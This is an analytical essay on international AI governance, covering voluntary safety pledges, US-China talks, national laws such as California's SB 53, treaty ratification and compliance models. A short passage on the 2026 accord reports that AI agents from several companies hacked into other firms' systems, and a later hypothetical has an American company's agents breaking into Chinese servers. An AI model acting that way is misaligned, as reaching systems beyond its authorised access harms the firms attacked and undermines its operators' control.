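Companies did best where the promise helped them sell. Every firm wants customers to know what its model can do. Protecting model weights and telling a government about dangers bring in little revenue, and the public evidence there is thin. (The paper also gives 22.9 per cent for model weights in one place, but only 17 per cent fits the scores it reports for individual companies.)

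A company can score low without having broken a promise. Companies promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting, and they may have good security reasons not to disclose how they guard their model weights. Some signers largely do not develop models, so they have few weights to guard. But Wang and colleagues also scored generously. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

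A high score does not prove that the pledge worked either. OpenAI and Anthropic might have tested their models just as thoroughly without the White House pledge. The researchers did not compare signers with similar companies that had not signed, or with the signers' own behaviour before 2023, so the scores measure visible compliance and not how much the pledge changed what companies did. The researchers acknowledge this when they recommend that companies publish a report, six months after making a pledge, on what they did because of it.

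The six signers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten averaged 41 per cent. The forum publishes technical reports partly meant to help companies meet voluntary commitments, so peer support may have contributed to its members' better performance. But its members are also the largest developers, with the most staff to write documentation and the most public attention, and these data are not enough to separate the two explanations.

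An earlier check reached similar conclusions. For the first anniversary of the pledge, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signers what they had done, and six replied. She found progress on technical measures such as adversarial testing and watermarks, but less evidence of information sharing and public reporting.

Later events suggest that companies revise their promises when competition increases. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which the company denied. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a 2023 promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety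 measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

The last two cases fit the Stag Hunt, a game in which each side cooperates only if it expects the other to. They also weaken the case for separate company policies. If OpenAI's safeguards depend on what its rivals do, one careless competitor can lead OpenAI to loosen them, which gives the remaining companies a reason to loosen theirs.

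Companies do sometimes restrain themselves. *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026, the day before the White House meeting, OpenAI said it was delaying its Astra 6.1 model because internal tests had found that it did not meet safety standards. The Seoul signers promised this kind of restraint, but it is unclear how much the promise mattered, since a company also has commercial reasons not to release a model that might embarrass it. In the months before the accord, AI agents from several companies had caused such embarrassment by hacking into other firms, and the accord includes controls against models that gain access to systems in unintended ways.

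### Informal deals between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have also used informal promises. On 20 September 2026, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, a few days before a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. The next day he told CNBC that the two sides had agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI, including an "incident line" for communicating about safety incidents. According to the news report *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, the two sides planned to meet again in Shenzhen and work out which dangers mattered most, such as uncontrollable agents or criminal hackers.

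The two governments got this far quickly partly because they left out the hardest subject, American export controls on advanced chips. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports that the controls were not on the agenda. Keohane observed of the Law of the Sea that many linked issues can make an agreement harder to reach.

It is less clear what China accepted. Bessent told reporters that the United States had "proposed" a notification mechanism, and Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported on 21 September that Beijing had not said whether it agreed. The summit then ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Both governments would have published the same text if they had signed a treaty, but the public account of this deal comes largely from the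 United States.

It is also uncertain whether the planned dialogue has taken place. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Bessent as saying the two countries had launched it, but six days later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due that month. Bessent therefore seems to have announced the launch before any substantive meeting.

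EconoTimes adds that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The missing reporting threshold matters most. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese firm's servers, did little damage and stopped, Washington could decide that the incident was too minor to report, and Beijing could not show that Washington had broken its promise. A bargain can enforce itself only if there is some chance of catching a cheat, and here neither side has defined cheating.

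A precise text would solve part of this problem without a treaty. The two governments could list the events that trigger an alert, name the offices that send and receive it, and set a deadline in hours. They could also test the line regularly with harmless messages, so that they would notice a failure to answer before a crisis.

In November 2026 the United States and China reached an understanding on human control of military AI, with no stated way to monitor it. It followed a narrower agreement in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Monitoring such a promise would mean looking inside a rival's command systems, which neither military is likely to allow. The promise therefore restrains each side only as far as it already wants to be restrained. It may still be useful, because a general who wants to keep an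 officer in the chain of command can cite it, and because both sides gain by avoiding a war started by a machine.

### Whether pledges delay law or prepare it

Critics fear that voluntary commitments replace regulation. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents of the Paris Call, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The French safety group CeSIA also said that it lacked teeth. Wang and colleagues worry that a public promise can give the illusion of significant action while the company changes nothing. Voters and legislators who believe the illusion have less reason to demand a law.

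American federal policy gives the critics some support. Five of the six companies in the 2026 accord had already signed the 2023 commitments, which were supposed to last until regulation arrived. Three years later, the White House responded to public alarm with another voluntary agreement. The new accord says only that it may "over time" make sense to turn its measures into law.

The opposing argument is that pledges make laws easier to pass. A company that has already written a safety policy loses little when a law requires one, and may welcome a law that puts the same burden on its rivals. Legislators can borrow terms and methods that companies have tried. Laws now require several practices that companies once promised.

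| Practice | Where companies or governments promised it | Where law requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Seoul (2024) | California's SB 53, in force since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
| Report serious incidents | G7 code (2023), Paris Call (2026) | California, within 15 days; New York, within 72 hours |
| Let outsiders check | White House (2023 and 2026) | Illinois's SB 315, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
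| Protect whistleblowers | Paris Call (2026) | California |

This sequence does not prove that the pledges caused the laws. In 2024, California's legislators passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. The following year they passed SB 53, which relies more on publication and reporting. The companies' existing safety policies probably made SB 53 easier to accept. It is harder to tell whether those policies also helped defeat SB 1047.

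Sometimes a law comes before the pledge. Illinois required independent audits in July 2026, two months before the White House Accord included them, and California protected whistleblowers before the governments in Paris promised to. A later pledge can extend a practice to companies or countries that the state's law does not reach. It can also give companies a softer national alternative to cite when arguing against more state laws. Outlook India describes the accord as an alternative to immediate government regulation.

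On this evidence, pledges seem to prepare the way for disclosure laws much more than for laws that limit what companies may build. In Seoul, companies promised to withhold dangerous models, but California's SB 53 has no direct equivalent. It requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk but does not ban models above some level of danger.

### How national law can enforce a pledge

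California's SB 53 gives a company's own safety promises legal force. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and if it does not, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that promises in its framework to withhold certain models therefore violates the law if it releases them. Legislators do not have to define which models are too dangerous, which suits a technology that changes within months.

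Companies write the safety frameworks they are held to, which weakens enforcement. Once a promise carries a penalty, a company's lawyers have a reason to make it vaguer. A company that wants to release a model can also amend its framework first, as long as it publishes and explains the change. Minimum content requirements and outside audits can limit this. The Illinois audits will be informative only if auditors are allowed to criticise a weak framework as well as check whether the company followed it.

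The European Union's AI Act places duties on every company that offers general-purpose models in the EU, and a voluntary code of practice, published by the European Commission in July 2025, sets out how to meet them. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable, which is close to the Seoul promise. They still set the criteria for that judgement, but a regulator can now question them.

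The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $30 billion, the maximum would be $900 million, compared with about $1 million for one violation of the Californian law. A penalty that small will rarely outweigh the gain from releasing a model months early, so the Californian law depends more on publicity and the damage a court case does to a company's reputation.

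Laws that predate AI can also help enforce a promise. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has used this power against firms that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy principles agreed between the United States and the EU. An AI company that falsely advertised outside testing would run the same risk. In a negligence case, a court could consider the industry's promises when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. Bessent has argued that developers should be liable when their agents go rogue, and the governments that signed the Paris Call recognised a need to clarify responsibility for large-scale damage, including across borders.

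All of these routes work better when the original promise is specific. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, apply only to companies whose business it fits, and let the public check compliance. A regulator or judge needs the same things. The 2023 signers' promise to "advance privacy" is almost useless in court. A promise to let a named institute test each model for thirty days before release could go into a statute nearly word for word.

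Domestic law can enforce a company's safety commitments, but not promises between governments. California can penalise a company that ignores its own safety framework, but no American or Chinese court will penalise the other country's government for not reporting an incident.

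## What a treaty costs to negotiate and bring into force

Governments that want more than a pledge from each other can write the promise into a treaty. The main burden is time. Officials may spend years negotiating the text, and the treaty then binds nobody until enough governments have won approval for it at home.

### Six stages, and an AI treaty stuck at the fourth

The Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, focuses mainly on human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than catastrophic risk. Any AI safety treaty would still have to go through the same stages of negotiation and entry into force.

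| Stage | What happens | Main cost | The AI convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments agree to negotiate and settle the subject | Studies, arguments about scope | May 2019 to early 2022 |
| Drafting | Negotiators agree on a text | Officials' time, concessions | June 2022 to March 2024 |
| Signature | Governments announce that they mean to join | Small | From 5 September 2024 |
| Ratification | Each government completes its approval process at home | Legislators' time, risk of defeat | One, by the EU, on 15 May 2026 |
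| Entry into force | The treaty starts to bind once enough parties have ratified | Waiting for others | Not yet |
| Amendment | Parties change the text | Repeating much of the above | Every party must accept |

Setting the mandate for the treaty took longer than drafting it. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova (2025) traces the treaty to May 2019, when the Committee of Ministers, the organisation's decision-making body, called for a study of whether a legal framework was feasible. An expert committee spent 2020 on that study and 2021 on the possible elements of a treaty. A second committee published a first draft in June 2022, three years after the process began.

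The feasibility study recommended considering a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and leaves each state wide discretion in applying them. It gave three reasons: detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to join a framework convention, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

The negotiators held ten plenary meetings and an unknown number of confidential drafting sessions. The 46 member states took part, along with the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States, Japan and Israel. Another 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. The negotiators worked quickly by treaty standards. The ministers adopted the text in May 2024, and nine states and the EU signed it in Vilnius that September.

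Signing a treaty does not oblige a state to carry it out. Under the general law of treaties, a signatory only has to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it decides whether to ratify. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

Only the EU has ratified the treaty so far, on 15 May 2026 during a ministers' meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). Some commentary still says that nobody has ratified it. Stoyanova wrote in 2025 that no state had, and that is still strictly true because the EU is an organisation of states.

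The EU took 20 months to ratify the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, even though it hardly had to change its law. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act already covered most of the convention's duties. The Commission took nine months to propose ratification. The European Parliament consented in March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the EU formally ratified the convention two months later.

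Countries that need new laws take longer. Switzerland signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in March 2025, and Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) reports that in late October 2026 the government was still taking stock of where its authorities use AI. PCtipp's *Schweizer Massnahmen zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* reports that Swiss law-making usually takes several years, so the government is promoting voluntary codes in the meantime.

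After signing a treaty, a country may have to complete several domestic steps before ratifying it. Switzerland signed the UN agreement on protecting the high seas in February 2025. According to Swissinfo's *Bundesrat startet Vernehmlassung zum Hochseeschutzabkommen* (2026), a public consultation on ratifying it ran until October 2026. The government must then send a proposal to parliament, and citizens can demand a referendum on parliament's decision. The agreement had already entered into force in January 2026 without Switzerland.

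### Who can bring the convention into force

The convention's ratification threshold looks low. Under the Council of Europe (2024) text, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the organisation's member states, and enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The EU counts as one of the five but is not a member state, so four more parties must ratify, at least three of them member states.

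The EU's way of joining makes it harder to get the three required ratifications from Council of Europe members. All 27 EU countries are members, but the Commission concluded that only the EU should become a party, because the convention overlaps so much with EU law. If the other parties refuse to give the EU 27 votes, the Commission will propose letting EU countries join as well. For now, the three ratifications have to come from the other 19 members. Fifteen of these have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, but none has ratified.

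A Council of Europe leaflet counts all the G7 countries among the signatories, which is true only because the EU signed on behalf of France, Germany and Italy.

The delay appears normal compared with older Council of Europe conventions. The data protection convention opened for signature in January 1981 and entered into force in 1985. The cybercrime convention, which has the same threshold as the AI convention (five ratifications, including three from members), took 31 months. To match that, the AI convention would need all four missing ratifications by the end of December 2026. Both older conventions drew more than fifty parties, so a treaty that starts slowly can still gain wide membership. But a four-year delay matters more for rules about AI systems, which developers replace within months, than it did for data protection.

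Amending the treaty takes even longer, because the Committee of Ministers must approve any change and every party must then accept it before it takes effect. This means one government can block a change by doing nothing.

### How a choice about private companies bought signatures

The first drafts covered AI activities by both public bodies and private companies. They also gave individuals specific rights, including access to records, review by a human and notice that they were dealing with an AI system. In July 2023 the negotiators published a new draft that removed the direct coverage of companies and most of the specific rights, and the final text did not restore them.

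The final version fully covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose, and must declare how it will do so. A party can apply the convention's principles to these companies or take "other appropriate measures". The Council of Europe (2024) adds in its explanatory report that these measures can be voluntary, so a government that signed the treaty could meet this duty by collecting pledges like the White House Accord.

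Three parties had registered their choice by October 2026. Norway will apply the principles to companies, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. The others do not have to choose until they ratify.

Critics blamed the weaker text on the participation of countries such as the United States. Outsiders cannot check this because the Council of Europe keeps the negotiating positions secret, but the order of events is consistent with it. The Biden administration had no general AI law to apply to companies and little prospect of getting one through Congress, and it signed on the first day. Canada and Japan signed five months later. Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција* reports that Igor Filkov, North Macedonia's justice minister, especially welcomed the convention's flexibility when his country signed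 in May 2026. His government still had to study what ratification would involve.

Negotiators reached agreement by accepting limited obligations. Parties must "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so existing laws may be enough, and the explanatory report states that the convention creates no new human rights obligations. The convention excludes national defence and lets parties exclude national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. This last exclusion would cover limits on training and most rules on testing before release.

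Stoyanova disagrees that abstract duties are necessarily weak. The convention requires AI activities to be consistent with human rights law, and she expects its principles to guide how courts develop that law. Her argument is fair for European states, which answer to the European Court of Human Rights, but much weaker for the United States, Canada and Japan, which do not.

The United States accepted a softer treaty in 2024 but has not ratified it, so the concession has not yet achieved its purpose. The softer text also places weaker obligations on parties without strong domestic AI law.

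### Why the ozone treaty was quick

The AI convention's drafting time compares well with that of older treaties.

| Treaty | Time to negotiate | From opening for signature to entry into force | Ratifications needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Over 3 years, to 1968 | 20 months | United States, Soviet Union, Britain and 40 others |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 9 months, to September 1987 | 15 months | 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption |
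| Chemical Weapons Convention | 12 years, to 1992 | 51 months | 65 states |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Under 3 years, to 1996 | Not in force after 30 years | 44 named states |
| AI convention | 21 months, to March 2024 | Not in force after 27 months | 5 signatories |

The nine months spent negotiating the Montreal Protocol, which limits the gases that destroy the ozone layer, slightly understate how long the agreement took. Governments had already spent years on the Vienna Convention of 1985, a framework treaty that committed them to cooperate on ozone without setting any limits. When negotiations on the protocol began in December 1986, that text was in place and the main disagreements were well known.

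The ozone negotiations also benefited from clear evidence and favourable economics. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which gave ministers a measurement of the danger that they could understand. A few companies made most of the gases responsible. The largest, DuPont, said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes within about five years if the market justified it. American firms had already lost most of the aerosol market to a domestic ban in 1978, so they preferred a treaty that also restrained their European rivals. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting the gases would bring the United States about $1.4 trillion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion, even if no other country followed.

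The treaty's terms helped too. Poor countries got ten extra years to comply, and the treaty at first required only a 50 per cent cut in the main gases. Parties could not buy the gases from countries outside the treaty, and later could not sell to them either, so each new member made it more expensive to stay out.

Frontier AI also has few producers, but it has almost none of the other advantages. There is no cheaper, safer substitute for a more capable model, the expected profits are enormous, and rival governments have no measure of the danger that they all accept.

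The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear test explosions, was negotiated in under three years but has not entered into force. It first needs ratification by 44 named states that had nuclear reactors. India, one of the 44, had already said it would not sign when the negotiations ended. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Requiring named states to ratify ensures that a treaty covers the countries that matter once it is in force, but it also lets any one of them block it.

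Even so, the treaty has had some effect. Its preparatory commission runs monitoring stations around the world, and only North Korea is known to have set off a nuclear test explosion in the first quarter of this century. Other pressures also held the nuclear powers back from testing, so it is hard to tell how much of their restraint is due to the treaty.

An AI treaty could instead copy the Montreal rule and enter into force when countries with a certain share of the world's AI computing power have ratified it. Negotiators would have to set the share high enough that the treaty could not take effect without both the United States and China. That would give two countries a veto, which is better than giving one to 44, and each of the two could probably block any serious limit on training anyway.

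### Depth and compliance

States keep most of their treaties most of the time. In the 1990s the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes concluded from this that treaties need little enforcement, because breaches mostly come from vague wording or a lack of administrative capacity. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states comply so well because most treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. The more a treaty requires beyond that, the more a state gains by breaking it, and the more punishment it takes to deter a breach.

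A small model shows the effect. Let *e* be how far each of two countries goes beyond what it would have done without the treaty. Suppose this costs the country e² and benefits the other by e. If both comply, each gains e − e², which is largest at e = 0.5. A country that cheats saves e². Putting these values into the earlier condition for a bargain that enforces itself gives a minimum discount factor of

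e / (e + p(1 − e)),

where p is again the chance of detection in each round.

| Depth of the promise (e) | Gain to each if both comply | Gain from cheating | Minimum discount factor, certain detection | Minimum discount factor, one chance in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

If a government values next year at 60 per cent of this year and detection is poor, it will keep the shallowest promise and break the other two. Governments that foresee this will sign only the shallow treaty. A researcher who later studies the record will find perfect compliance with little enforcement, but would be wrong to conclude that a deep treaty could also do without enforcement.

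The convention is likely to produce a record of high compliance that overstates its effect. Parties will report on their measures within two years of joining, and the EU will be able to list its AI Act, which it passed before it signed the convention. The convention's effect includes only measures that parties would not have taken without it, such as a country writing its first AI law in order to ratify.

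One weakness in the argument of Downs and his colleagues is that it depends on what states would have done without the treaty. Nobody observes this, so it is easy to call any successful treaty shallow after the fact. Some treaties start shallow and become deeper. The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in 1990 to phase out the main gases completely, three years after agreeing only to halve them. The convention's preamble allows for further agreements on specific issues, so it could deepen in the same way, although it has no trade measures to put pressure on states.

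### Depth and participation

A treaty can also fail because states stay out. The economist Scott Barrett asked how many countries would join a treaty if each could leave freely and nobody could punish outsiders, first in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and later in his book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003).

A simplified version has 20 identical countries. Each can cut its pollution at a cost of 1, and each cut benefits every country, including the one that makes it, by b. A treaty's members make the cuts only if they gain as a group. The treaty is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

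| | Small benefit (b = 0.06) | Large benefit (b = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Countries in the stable treaty | 17 | 3 |
| Total gain if all 20 cut | 4 | 140 |
| Total gain under the treaty | 3.4 | 21 |
| Share of the possible gain | 85% | 15% |

In the first case, the treaty hardly matters and nearly every country joins. Each of the 17 members gets a benefit of 1.02 for a cost of 1. If one left, the others would get only 0.96 each and would stop cutting, so every member has a reason to stay. In the second case, the treaty matters most, but almost no country joins. Three members are enough to make the cuts worthwhile, and a fourth country would get 1.2 by staying outside but only 0.6 by joining.

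Barrett's results are less gloomy for frontier AI than for the climate, because so few countries have leading developers. If only two countries matter, and each gains from cutting back only when the other does too, a stable treaty includes both. The other 18 countries matter again if companies can move. A strict treaty between the United States and China would give a third country a reason to offer developers electricity, land and freedom from the treaty's limits.

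The ozone negotiators solved this with trade restrictions that made it expensive to stay outside the treaty. Restricting access to advanced chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain, could plausibly do the same for AI. A paper on the governance of computing power describes it as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Because it is excludable, a treaty's members could refuse to supply non-members, but this only works if the countries that control the supply chain are members.

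### What the record shows about results

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Steven Hoffman and colleagues, 2022), the largest review of treaty outcomes, gathered 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties and combined the 82 of higher quality in a statistical analysis. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on human rights, the environment, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not.

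Hoffman's team also compared design features that negotiators can choose, and found that only an enforcement mechanism had the potential to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. They think the effects treaties do have come mainly from persuasion and changing norms early on, and less from slow legal processes.

The AI convention belongs to the group of treaties with the weakest record. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and each appoints its own national overseer. The parties' conference can make recommendations, but the convention gives it no power to penalise violations.

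The review doesn't settle how well every future treaty will work, partly because an average can hide large differences between countries. The political scientist Beth Simmons found in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that human rights treaties made the most difference in countries that were neither stable democracies nor firm dictatorships, where local activists could use them in court and in politics. The Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty, is a clear success, and it fits the finding on enforcement because it has trade measures.

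The good results for finance have drawn the opposite objection, that they overstate the effect of treaties. In 2000 Simmons reported that countries which accepted a treaty duty under International Monetary Fund rules not to restrict ordinary international payments were more likely to leave those payments free. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the countries that signed were mostly those already able and willing to comply. Once she allowed for this, most of the effect disappeared. The same year, Simmons and Daniel Hopkins compared similar countries that had and had not signed, and still found an effect. A treaty's influence is therefore hard to measure even with good data on dozens of countries over decades, and a frontier AI treaty with two or three parties would provide far less data.

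### The case for a binding AI safety treaty

Advocates of a treaty point to failed voluntary promises, such as the safety policies that OpenAI and Anthropic loosened with their rivals in mind. A binding rule that covered every developer would remove competition as an excuse, but a national law cannot do this if the rival is in another country.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and proposes a conditional AI safety treaty. The treaty would set a threshold for training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Auditors would examine models above the threshold, along with their developers' information security and internal governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable.

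Making a pause conditional on audit results lets governments that disagree about the danger sign the same text. Suppose a sceptical government thinks that a pause would cost it 100, that oversight would cost 4, and that there is a 5 per cent chance of the audits ever leading to a pause. Its expected cost is 9, compared with 100 for an immediate, unconditional pause. A worried government that puts the chance at 60 per cent has an expected cost of 64, but it also believes that the pause would prevent a disaster. Supporters of an unconditional pause would first have to convince the sceptical government of the danger.

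The other drafts that Scholefield and colleagues review mostly ask for more, and start at very different points.

| Draft | Where regulation starts (calculations in training) | Stronger measures |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | One international consortium develops all models above 10²⁴ |
| Bilge | 10²³ | A joint laboratory above the same level, and a ban above 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | |
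| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10²⁵ | |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Set by level of risk | A joint laboratory above "tolerable" risk, and a ban above "unacceptable" risk until adequate controls exist |

The lowest threshold is ten thousand times below the highest. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations of training compute. Developers passed that level years ago, so several of these drafts would regulate or ban models that people already use. The argument made by Downs and his colleagues implies that such treaties would need strong enforcement to hold, and inspection would be a large part of that enforcement.

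Advocates can fairly answer that the time a treaty takes depends on how much the main governments want it. After eight years of talks on nuclear testing, American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the text of the Limited Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks in July 1963. They signed it in August, the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September, and it entered into force in October. Only those three countries had to ratify it before it took effect. The treaty form would allow two or three determined governments to move as quickly on AI.

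Political demand for a treaty is growing, at least in Europe. *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, in The Brussels Times, reports that the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 in November 2026 for a resolution that included a call for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. Guterres's goal of a global framework within a year is possible if it requires only an agreed text, since the Montreal negotiators produced theirs in nine months. Even the Montreal treaty took 25 months from the first negotiating session to enter into force.

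The main difficulty with the conditional treaty is deciding when its condition has been met. Tests of dangerous capabilities are immature, and the UK's AI Security Institute has acknowledged that such tests cannot certify a system as safe. A model that answers biology questions well will not necessarily help an amateur make a weapon. The researcher Luca Righetti therefore wants tests whose results would convince policymakers to act, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts with a model's help could make a bioweapon. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to show that their models are safe.

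When the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually will be, Righetti's approach lets development continue, while Miotti and Wasil's stops it. Two governments could sign the same conditional treaty with opposite expectations about what happens in that case, so negotiators would have to specify it in the text. They would probably find this as hard as setting a limit outright.

The compute threshold would also need frequent revision, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Miotti and Wasil propose a yearly meeting in Geneva to review it, and other researchers think it may need review every couple of months. The Council of Europe's amendment rule, which requires every party to accept a change, would make either schedule impossible. The Montreal Protocol has a better model, because its parties can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on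 gases it already covers, without new ratification. The change binds even those who voted against it. Legislators would find such a clause harder to approve, since other governments could later tighten the limits they had accepted.

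## Whether a new international body is cheap to create

A limit on AI training that is reviewed every few months needs staff to collect the data, prepare the reviews and call the meetings, so most proposals for a strict AI treaty include a standing international body. Political scientists disagree about how hard it is to create one. Governments have set up several AI bodies since 2024, and their experience gives some support to both sides.

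### Creation as a last resort

Jupille, Mattli and Snidal (2013) argue in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* that governments create new institutions only when the other options have failed. Governments first use the body that everyone already associates with the problem, such as the World Health Organization for an unknown virus. If several bodies could handle the problem, they select the one that suits them best. In a North American trade dispute, for example, they might choose between the region's own trade agreement and the World Trade Organization. If no body fits, they try to change the basic rules of an existing one before creating another.

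The theory assumes that officials have limited time and foresight, so they start from what exists and stop at the first option that is good enough, rather than comparing every possible arrangement to find the best. *The Choice of International Institutions* (Jupille and Snidal, 2008), an earlier version of the argument, describes changing or creating institutions as "costlier and riskier" than using what is already there. Jupille and colleagues expect governments to create institutions rarely, and mostly after a breakdown or a major crisis. After the Second World War, for example, governments founded the World Bank, the IMF and NATO within a few years.

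One of their cases is the Mixed Courts of Egypt, the first international courts for commercial disputes. Governments were slow to create these courts, though they turned out to be very useful. Merchants were calling for such a system by the mid-nineteenth century, but the courts opened only in 1876, after long negotiations among the trading powers. By the mid-1920s they were deciding nearly 24,000 cases a year.

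### Cheaper kinds of body

Abbott and Faude agree that treaty-based organisations are expensive to create, but argue that governments now have cheaper options, so creating a new institution is no longer always the last resort. Their summary in E-International Relations, *Low-Cost Institutions*, reports the growth of three types of these cheaper institutions over about three decades.

| Type of body | At the start | At the end | Growth |
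|---|---|---|---|
| Informal organisations of governments, such as the G20 | 27 | 72 | 167% |
| Networks of officials, such as securities regulators | 25 | 141 | 464% |
| Cross-border partnerships of public and private bodies | 26 | 167 | 542% |

Meanwhile, treaty-making slowed. States deposited about 35 multilateral treaties with the UN in each decade from 1950 to 2000, but only 20 between 2000 and 2010 and none between 2011 and 2013. The last figure is weak evidence because it covers only three years, and the UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in April 2013. The counts of informal bodies come from separate datasets and do not measure how much each body does. Still, the total rose from 78 to 380, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments almost never create institutions.

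An international body with no treaty to ratify and few procedures is easy to create, but it has less authority. In 2003 a group of states formed the Proliferation Security Initiative to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction. Because they did this instead of trying to amend the Law of the Sea convention, they gained no new authority to stop ships on the high seas.

Abbott and Faude accept that informal bodies cannot adopt binding rules or support strong monitoring and enforcement. Such bodies therefore work poorly when governments disagree sharply about who gains, have good reason to cheat and cannot easily catch each other cheating. All three conditions apply to a limit on AI training, whereas agreeing on common test methods involves only some disagreement over whose method to use.

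The two theories are more compatible than their proponents' disagreement suggests. In the invented example below, creating a new body requires states to spend money and diplomatic effort and to give up some sovereignty.

| Option | Benefit | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the existing body | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Move the problem to another existing body | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Create an informal body | 6.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
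| Amend an existing treaty | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Found a treaty-based agency | 16 | 8 | 8 |

A government that compared all five options would found the agency. One that tried the cheapest options first and accepted anything worth at least 5 would amend the treaty if informal bodies did not exist. If they did exist, it would choose an informal body and never try the amendment or the agency. So when bodies are cheap to create, governments create more of them, as Abbott and Faude argue, but may also stop looking for something stronger. That is a loss only if the stronger options are available. If the amendment had a 50 per cent chance of failing after the diplomats had done all the work, its expected net value would fall from 6 to 1, and the informal body would be a much better choice.

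### The safety institutes and the UN bodies

The network of AI safety institutes is close to what Abbott and Faude describe. Governments announced it at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November with nine countries and the European Union as members. No legislature had to ratify it. Before the meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's Llama models together and learned that small differences in method could change the results. Agreeing on methods is a coordination problem, and a network of technical staff can make progress on it without the power to punish.

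The network has also been easy to change. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. That December the network dropped "safety" from its own name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A treaty body would probably have needed a formal amendment to change its name. This flexibility also makes the network hard to rely on, because a government that values its safety work has no legal way to make the others continue it.

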